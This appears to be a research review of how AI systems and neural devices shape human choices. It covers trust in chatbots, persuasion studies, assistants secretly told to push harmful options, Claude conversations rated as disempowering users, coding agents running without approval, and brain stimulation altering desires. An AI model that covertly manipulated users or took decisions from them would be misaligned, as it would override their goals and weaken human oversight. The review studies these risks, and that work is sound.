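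People with a chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 percent of the chatbot's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. Those with one solved 71 percent when it was right and about 32 percent when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

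Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which someone gives a particular job to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the problem.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. If those who opened the chat would otherwise have been right 46 percent of the time, like the people who had no chatbot, the overall results imply that a wrong answer from the chatbot cut their accuracy to about 19 percent. That would mean the wrong answer misled roughly 60 percent of the people who would have been right without it.

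People may resist AI advice better if they commit to their own answer first. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in only 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed. But judging faces is very different from solving puzzles, so answering first may not be why they switched less often.

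Money and immediate feedback also helped people reject wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 percent of them, compared with 20 percent among the other participants.

These experiments measured deference on matters of fact, where the participants and the researchers agreed on what counted as a right answer. The chatbot's mistakes served no goal that conflicted with the participants' goals. Deferring may have been reasonable, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, because a system that is usually right deserves some trust and few people would expect one to fail simple puzzles half the time. But if a hidden instruction can spread random mistakes this easily, it can probably also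 spread mistakes that are profitable to someone.

### What people add to an AI's decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the people were better at the task than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but adding people to an AI that was better than them made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

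Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

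In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision. So the people judging hotel reviews had some authority, but on balance they made the decisions less accurate. Someone who merged with a much more capable AI would often do the same, which would give her a reason to stop overruling it even if nobody pressed her to.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one lasted a single session of 30 decisions and gave people no feedback on how their decisions turned out. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the pairs tended to do better than either partner alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by about the same amount.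 The positive figure is quite uncertain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which will be harder as AI takes on questions that people can't answer themselves.

People can also contribute without having the final say. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that statistically combining diagnoses from physicians and language models was more accurate than relying on either group alone. All of this research measures performance on a shared goal, so it shows how much a person's knowledge helps the pair but very little about whose goals would win in a conflict.

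### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants can influence people without giving them advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favoring one side. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's suggestions, and were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterward.

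A larger study from 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about social issues. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. The assistant therefore controlled their options, while they still had some reason to regard the text as their own. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, and its findings may not extend to assistants without a strong opinion.

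These experiments come closer to measuring a change of goals than the puzzle experiments do, because people's stated views changed as well as their answers. But they don't show whether people's values had changed or whether people had just spent ten minutes thinking about one side of the question.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

The most direct tests give the assistant an aim that conflicts with its user's. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered made-up situations involving either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI assistant. Some assistants had instructions to help, while others had instructions to covertly promote a harmful option.

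In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with a manipulative assistant and 13 percent with a helpful one. For purchases, they did so in about 60 percent of cases with a manipulative assistant and either 28 or 36 percent with a helpful one (the paper gives both numbers). Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, so the hidden aim was enough to produce the effect. At least three-quarters of the people with manipulative assistants considered them helpful.

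The choices were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money or relationships. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a simpler choice between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less influence than the chatbot.

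The fund experiment distinguishes mistaken beliefs from changed goals better than most experiments do. An investor who wants a good return has no reason to pick the worse fund, so the people who picked it most likely still wanted a good return but had misjudged which fund was better. Even so, the chatbot's aim governed a substantial share of the choices by the intervention test.

The Commonplace (2026), a research digest, describes a shopping experiment in which a conversational AI tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. If those products were about as good as the others, the sponsors gained a lot of control over what shoppers chose while doing them little harm.

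### AI against expert persuaders

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that persuaded its user honestly could still change what she did, but she would have had a chance to disagree.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research,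 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who had practiced against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

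The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Reasons that people can inspect in principle may therefore offer little protection if they arrive faster than anyone can check them.

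This result casts doubt on Musk's argument that more bandwidth would keep AI on the human's side. In these conversations, letting the AI send more made it more persuasive, and a faster connection into the brain might do the same unless it also helped people check what they received. The experiment can't show whether the AI would become even more persuasive if it sent information faster than people can read.

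People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

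Influence depends on the model and its training too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, training for persuasion made some models up to 51 percent more convincing. A company could therefore give its AI more influence over users by changing only the AI.

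### How long the influence lasts

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither chat had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

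Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This pattern fits a temporary change in what people had in mind better than a lasting change in their goals, although a single conversation would probably do little to change anyone's goals.

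An AI that people use every day could repeat its arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

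Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Their study is the best evidence here against the fear that daily use will quietly reshape people's views. Judging by the earlier study, much of the 21-point effect might also have faded within months. But the covert chatbot depended on its users to mention economic policy, which many people rarely do. An AI implant that helped determine what its user thought about next could raise a subject at any time.

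### When warnings help

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such systems can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced how much their views changed by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

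However, warnings failed in the writing experiments. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they warned people about the AI's bias before and after, and "nothing helped". Greubel and colleagues likewise found that their chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in the choice. The difference may arise because people in a political argument can recognize the AI's case and prepare to resist it, while a suggestion that finishes their own sentence hardly looks like an argument.

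Distrust can also lead people to reject accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions they held. A short message that the AI was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive, so more of them kept their mistaken beliefs. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, incentives and feedback led people to follow more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

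### Low stakes and an easy exit

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and put at most a few dollars at risk. Participants could close the window and never speak to the AI again. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Long-term use outside the laboratory may differ from these experiments in other ways too.

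The researchers also chose each AI's goal. Their results show how much influence a company or government might gain by writing an AI's instructions, but not what an AI with goals of its own would try to do.

None of these experiments clearly shows people adopting an AI's goals. A better test would measure how people weigh, say, income against free time, then give some of them an assistant that favors income and the others one that favors free time. After a year, everyone would choose between jobs without AI help and with full information about each job. If the two groups chose differently, wrong beliefs about the jobs would be unlikely to explain the difference.

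Closer coupling would give an AI more information about its user. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to signals from its users' bodies without telling them. The hidden adaptation affected persuasion, but the study covered only 96 conversations and couldn't establish how. An implant could pick up much more detailed signals, and its user would find it much harder to stop using.

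## Trials and case reports of devices that act on the nervous system

Devices connected to the nervous system are the closest existing cases to a physical merger with AI, because they can bypass the words and pictures that a chatbot has to use to influence people. Some only read from the nervous system, while others write to it. None of the devices described here had general intelligence or broad goals. They moved a cursor, relieved a tremor or steered a worm, and any goals they had came from the people who built them or chose their settings.

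### Guessing what the user wants

Brain signals recorded through the scalp are too noisy to steer a robot arm well. In *shared control*, software infers what the user is trying to do and helps finish it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) distinguishes systems that infer a goal and then carry it out alone from systems that keep combining the user's commands with predictions.

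The inference can draw on the user's habits as well as her brain signals, and this can cost her control. Suppose a woman who can't move or speak wants water nine evenings in ten and wine on the tenth, and software reads her choice correctly from her brain 80 percent of the time. When the signal indicates wine, the probability that she wants it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.31$$

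Software that picks the more likely drink will therefore bring water every evening, even when she wants wine. It will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it followed the signal. By the intervention test, her wishes on any given evening have no effect on what it brings, although her long-run habits do. If the software took a second, independent reading and brought wine only when both readings indicated it, she would get wine on 64 percent of the evenings she wanted it, and overall accuracy would rise to about 93 percent.

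Systems that share control along the way often blend two commands:

$$\text{direction} = \alpha \times \text{robot's command} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{user's command}$$

If the two commands are equally strong and $\alpha$ is 0.75, a user who pushes at a right angle to the robot's course shifts it by only about 18 degrees. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm this way with a joystick. More help from the robot improved performance but weakened people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. The person and the robot were trying to reach the same object, so the weaker feeling is no evidence that the robot's goals had displaced the person's. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so anyone could stop it by letting go.

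### The UCLA copilots

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Jonathan Kao's UCLA laboratory tested two AI copilots on three healthy people and a man paralyzed from the waist down, all wearing EEG caps. One copilot helped them move a cursor to targets on a screen. The other helped them move blocks with a robot arm. This second copilot used a camera to find the blocks and the crosses marking where they belonged, and it automatically picked up or put down a block when the arm came within 2.54 centimeters of a suitable spot.

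*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the copilot made healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets with the cursor, and the paralyzed man 3.9 times as fast. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), he also moved four blocks with the arm in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do at all without the copilot. A shorter test required participants to move just one block to one cross:

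| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Even with help, the paralyzed man succeeded in less than a third of these trials, but his success rate in the four-block task was 93 percent. One likely reason is that he could pick up a misplaced block and move it in the four-block task, while the shorter test ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere.

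The copilot sometimes inferred the wrong goal. In four of the man's seven longer trials, it acted only on the block or cross that scored highest on a formula combining distance and direction of movement. It once picked up the wrong block, and it twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. Each error seems to have delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

His goals governed which block the arm moved, because if he had wanted a different one he would have steered toward it. But the researchers controlled his options. The software searched the camera's image only for objects matching the descriptions "small cube" and "cross", so he couldn't have used the arm to fetch a glass of water.

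In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says this kind of help doesn't take control away from the user. That seems fair for the task with blocks on a table, where the man could see each mistake and undo it. It would be less true of the woman who never gets wine. Fernández also cautions that the trial had only one patient and that its tasks weren't meant to resemble daily life. The researchers evaluated two other paraplegic people for a day but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well.

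### Trials of shared control in 2026

In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) came very close to running the intervention test. They used brain activity recorded from monkeys reaching for targets, and a simulated robot arm that could pick up one of three cubes. They had trained the robot on scenes that gave no clue about which cube to take. The software read the brain activity once, and the robot did the rest using its cameras. The best version of the system lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes.

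The researchers then swapped in activity recorded when the monkey was aiming in a different direction. In the 16 scenes with another cube in that direction, the robot went for that cube 13 times and lifted nothing the other three times. The monkey's recorded goal therefore governed the choice of cube, while the robot worked out how to grasp it.

The result is this clear only because the researchers removed every other clue. A household robot would have many, including its user's habits. The software also read the signal only once, so it would have missed a real user changing her mind halfway through.

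How well software can identify the target of a movement also depends on which brain area it reads. In some trials a barrier forced the monkey to start reaching away from its target. Before the cue to move, Li and colleagues could identify the target's direction 59 percent of the time from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, but only 31 percent of the time from the primary motor cortex. An AI that read only the primary motor cortex might mistake the initial direction of the reach for the direction of the target.

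*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, in which 30 healthy people used robots to fetch food and drink in a simulated kitchen. At the middle level of automation, users looked at an object and imagined a movement to choose what the robot should do with it. If the software misread them, they could clench their jaw to switch the robot to the other action. At the highest level, they only chose between two drinks and two meals, and the robot did everything else.

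Users generally preferred the highest level of automation because it took the least work, although the middle level worked better with noisy brain signals. The lowest level, which required the most manual control, gave them the weakest sense of agency. Collier and colleagues found the opposite with a joystick; the difference may be due to how laborious it was to steer by eye and brain signals. People can evidently feel more in control when they have fewer options, so their sense of control is a poor guide to whose goals govern the system.

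Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that a similar loss can go unnoticed when scores are good. A tired user might accept a fluent sentence that isn't quite what she meant, and a system that learned from what she accepted would then offer more like it. Nagarajan proposes changing how the AI assists while keeping the decoded brain signal the same. This would complete the intervention test, since Li and colleagues changed the brain's goal but not the AI's. The article is a proposal and reports no such experiment.

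### Rats and worms steered from outside

Stimulating the nervous system can give an outsider much more control. Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) reported in *Rat navigation guided by remote control* that an experimenter could steer rats much like robots. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team put electrodes in the brains of five rats and strapped electronics to their backs. The operator signaled a turn by stimulating the area that processes touch from the whiskers on that side, then rewarded the turn by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system. The rats learned this in five or ten minutes.

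The operator could change the rat's route from 500 meters away, so the operator's goals governed where it went. The rat complied because it wanted more stimulation. To get it, the rat climbed a tree and overcame its fear of brightly lit spaces, which rats normally avoid. But according to Innovations Report's *Remote-Controlled Rats*, even continuous stimulation couldn't make a rat jump from a dangerous height. The rat also handled its own climbing and balance, which the operator couldn't have done from a laptop.

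A human expert chose the rats' cues and rewards. Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024), in *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, instead let an algorithm learn how to steer an animal. They used *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long, genetically modified so that light switched certain nerve cells on or off. The algorithm was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns which actions bring the most reward. It received the worm's position and posture three times a second and could only turn a light on or off. It earned reward when the worm moved closer to a target the researchers had chosen.

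The agent learned from five hours of recordings of worms under randomly flashing light. It steered five of six genetically different lines of worms closer to the target than they got with no light or random light. It failed with the sixth, in which the light activated nerve cells that drive the muscles. Each agent depended on the wiring it had trained on. When the researchers paired the first line's agent with worms from the second line, the agent tended to drive the worms away from the target.

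The researchers also told the agent to steer worms to the wrong spot, half a centimeter from a patch of food. In the two most responsive lines, eight of ten worms left that spot and reached the food, although the agent was still trying to hold them there. Without the agent, none of ten reached the food. The agent's goal governed the long trip across the dish, and the worm's own goal seems to have governed the end. Some worms might have wandered into the food by chance, since it was only five body lengths away, but the obstacle trials also suggest that worm and agent both contributed. When the researchers scattered bits of paper in the way, 24 of 40 worms from these lines reached the food with an agent, compared with two of 40 without. The agent had never trained with obstacles, so the worms presumably found their own way around them.

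The worm experiment is the more worrying of the two for people considering an implant, because the agent didn't need to understand the worm's nervous system to steer it. But the worm has only 302 nerve cells, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. Nobody knows whether an AI could steer a person this way, or how much data it would need.

### Stimulation that changed what patients wanted

Doctors already alter brain activity with deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device, usually in the chest, sends pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. It can greatly reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. It occasionally affects mood and desires too.

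Bejjani and colleagues described one of the fastest such changes in 1999. When they stimulated a spot slightly below the usual target in a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease, she began to cry within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling passed within 90 seconds after they switched off the current.

Stimulation can also affect how people decide. Frank and colleagues (2007) had Parkinson's patients choose between options that had been rewarded at different rates. With stimulation off, patients took longer when two options were almost equally good, as healthy people do, but with it on they no longer slowed down. This could make someone impulsive without giving her any new desire, since she would act before she had finished weighing the ones she had.

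A Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder acquired a new desire. He had liked the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs for decades. Some months after his stimulator was switched on, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and soon listened to nothing else. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to his old favorites. The stimulation clearly contributed to the change, but nobody had intended it, so the new preference served no one's goals.

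In another Dutch case, from 2004, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease could move when his stimulator was on, but he was manic and ran up serious debts. With it off, he was sensible but bedridden. His doctors switched it off and asked him to decide, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. By the intervention test, the man without stimulation governed this decision, because the doctors would have left the device off if he had preferred that, whatever he would have said while manic.

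But control over the settings doesn't always protect a person. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who discovered that her stimulator for chronic pain also produced erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. She controlled the settings throughout, but the stimulation was changing what she wanted, and therefore how she used it.

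### Feeling that a device is part of oneself

People don't always recognize an outside influence on their actions. In the 1960s the physiologist José Delgado stimulated a patient's brain, which made him turn his head and look around. When asked why, the patient gave ordinary reasons, such as looking for his slippers. In a 2009 experiment by Desmurget and colleagues, electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex gave patients an urge to move, and a stronger current convinced some that they had moved when they hadn't. Urban's prediction that an AI's solution would feel like "I got it" is therefore plausible, but a person couldn't tell from that feeling where the solution had come from.

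Other patients notice that the device influences them but can't tell how much. A man who had treated his depression with a stimulator for seven years told researchers in 2016 that when he said something inappropriate, he wondered whether the cause was the device, his illness or himself. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, however, have said that stimulation let them be more fully themselves.

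Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that she and her implanted device had become one, although it could not send signals to her brain. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely so that she could take medication in time. When the company that made the device ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep it, but she had to have it removed. Another patient in the same trial found that the warnings made her feel she had no control, and became depressed.

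False warnings would have changed what Leggett did that day, so the device had influence over her even though it only read her brain activity. It worked by changing her beliefs, as a chatbot does, and she could ignore it. She still wanted to avoid seizures, and the device served that goal. Whether she could keep it depended on the company's finances.

### The dispute over personality change

Reports like these led many philosophers to assume that deep brain stimulation often changes who people are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and called this a "bubble". Articles on changes to personality, identity or agency had multiplied, but few researchers had studied patients directly, and much of the evidence came from single cases. Gilbert and his colleagues still considered such changes a serious ethical concern and wanted better ways to measure them. Gilbert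 himself had interviewed patients who felt estranged from themselves after surgery.

In the existing studies, patients and caregivers give different answers. Lewis and colleagues (2015) found that six of 27 Parkinson's patients thought their personality had changed a year after surgery, while ten of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. A patient might fail to notice a change because it had also affected her judgment, or a caregiver might mistake renewed energy for a new personality. The stimulation may not be the cause of a change, because doctors often reduce a patient's Parkinson's drugs after surgery. Those drugs can cause compulsive gambling, and cutting them can leave people apathetic.

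Gilbert and his colleagues are probably right that nobody knows how common these changes are. But a few cases can establish that stimulation sometimes changes what a person wants, particularly if the want disappears when the current is turned off and returns when it is turned back on. The frequency matters more to someone deciding whether to have surgery. It is weak evidence of what an AI could do with the same electrodes, because doctors try to avoid such changes, while an AI with its own goals might look for them.

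### Devices that both read and write

Some devices both read from the brain and write to it. *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* describes one that let a monkey move a virtual arm with its brain activity and feel artificial textures through stimulation. The researchers rewarded the monkey for touching one of the textures, and it learned to spend more time touching that one. The device wrote information to the monkey's brain, but the researchers' reward gave the monkey a reason to care about it.

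In newer treatments for Parkinson's disease, an algorithm adjusts brain stimulation in response to brain activity. Oehrn and colleagues (2024) tested this in four patients and found that it roughly halved the time they spent with their most bothersome symptom, compared with their usual stimulation. The patients named the symptom, and the algorithm could only raise or lower the current within limits the researchers had set.

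Nagarajan warns that such a system could improve a symptom in the short term while harming the patient's long-term health. The danger to self-government would be greater if the system targeted mood. A device that increased stimulation whenever its user felt dissatisfied might relieve pointless misery, but it might also calm her each time she thought about having it removed.

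## Records of how people and AI systems share decisions in use

Trials of brain devices involve a few people doing tasks that researchers chose. Chatbots and coding agents are much less tightly coupled to their users, but hundreds of millions of people use them for their own purposes, and the companies that run them keep records. These records show which decisions people leave to AI when the results matter to them. They are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because users choose which AI to use and what to ask it.

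### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were losing control to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland, she defers to it on a fact. If it pressures her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, she adopts a different value. If she is short of time and lets it write a public comment that misrepresents her position, she still keeps her own beliefs and values.

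Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if the AI confirms a delusion. They used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings were usually within one level of human ratings, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

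| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
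| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem is also concentrated in personal matters, where nobody can test whether the advice was right.

In these conversations about relationships, users mostly asked for the help Claude gave, so Claude did not have to take decisions from them. Some asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the message and came back for the next one. A few later told Claude, "it wasn't me". Users also rarely pushed back when Claude passed judgment on their partners or relatives.

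Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. However, the researchers identified many of those cases by the users' regret, so people seem to dislike losing control once they notice it.

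Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell what changed: Claude, its users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating.

Training AI on such ratings might teach it to disempower people. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward during training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into disempowering users, then checked which answers the preference model favored. Selecting those answers made little difference to how common disempowering answers were. The preference model didn't favor such answers the way users seemed to, but it did little to filter them out.

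### What the user would have done without the AI

Suppose two women each ask a chatbot whether to leave their partners, then ask it for a breakup message and send what it writes. The first had already decided to leave a month earlier, while the second would otherwise have talked to her sister and stayed. Their transcripts could be identical, even though the first woman's goals governed her decision and the second woman's may not have.

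Usage records can't distinguish the two, because they don't show what the user would have wanted or done without the AI. Regret is a poor substitute for that information, because the second woman may never go back to tell the chatbot she was wrong, and if it changed what she wants, she has nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual disempowerment a lower bound. But some users who regret a message may only regret how the other person took it, which would make the figures too high.

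A company could get better evidence fairly cheaply by asking some randomly chosen users to write down their plans before the chatbot answers. A month later, it could ask them what they did and whether they still endorse it.

### How much people leave to coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 percent.

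Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something went wrong. That seems plausible, but fatigue may also be part of the explanation. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93 percent in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. That rate could reflect careful users with a reliable agent or users who had stopped reading the requests.

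The reasons for stopping are more informative about goals. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which meant the agent chose the options. When users interrupted, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and only 5 percent were to change the request. Users and agents seem to have disagreed mostly about how to do the task. But Claude classified the reasons itself, and a user who didn't understand the options might not have realized that she wanted something else.

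People also supervise agents less on more complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, where few people can check every step. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers reviewed it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. According to Decrypt's account of the report, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

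A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile on speed, but neither suggests that people had stopped directing the work. However, the 88 percent figure measures only how often people took part, not how much they decided.

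### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have offset much of his advantage.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, beating teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov credited their method for the win. They were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and deciding which program to believe when the programs disagreed.

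That advantage didn't last. In a 2017 tournament of the same kind, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. Programs are now so much stronger than any human player that overruling one mid-game is usually a mistake. People can still choose the software, prepare openings and decide how long the computer thinks, but in correspondence chess, which allows computers, nearly all games between leading players end in draws.

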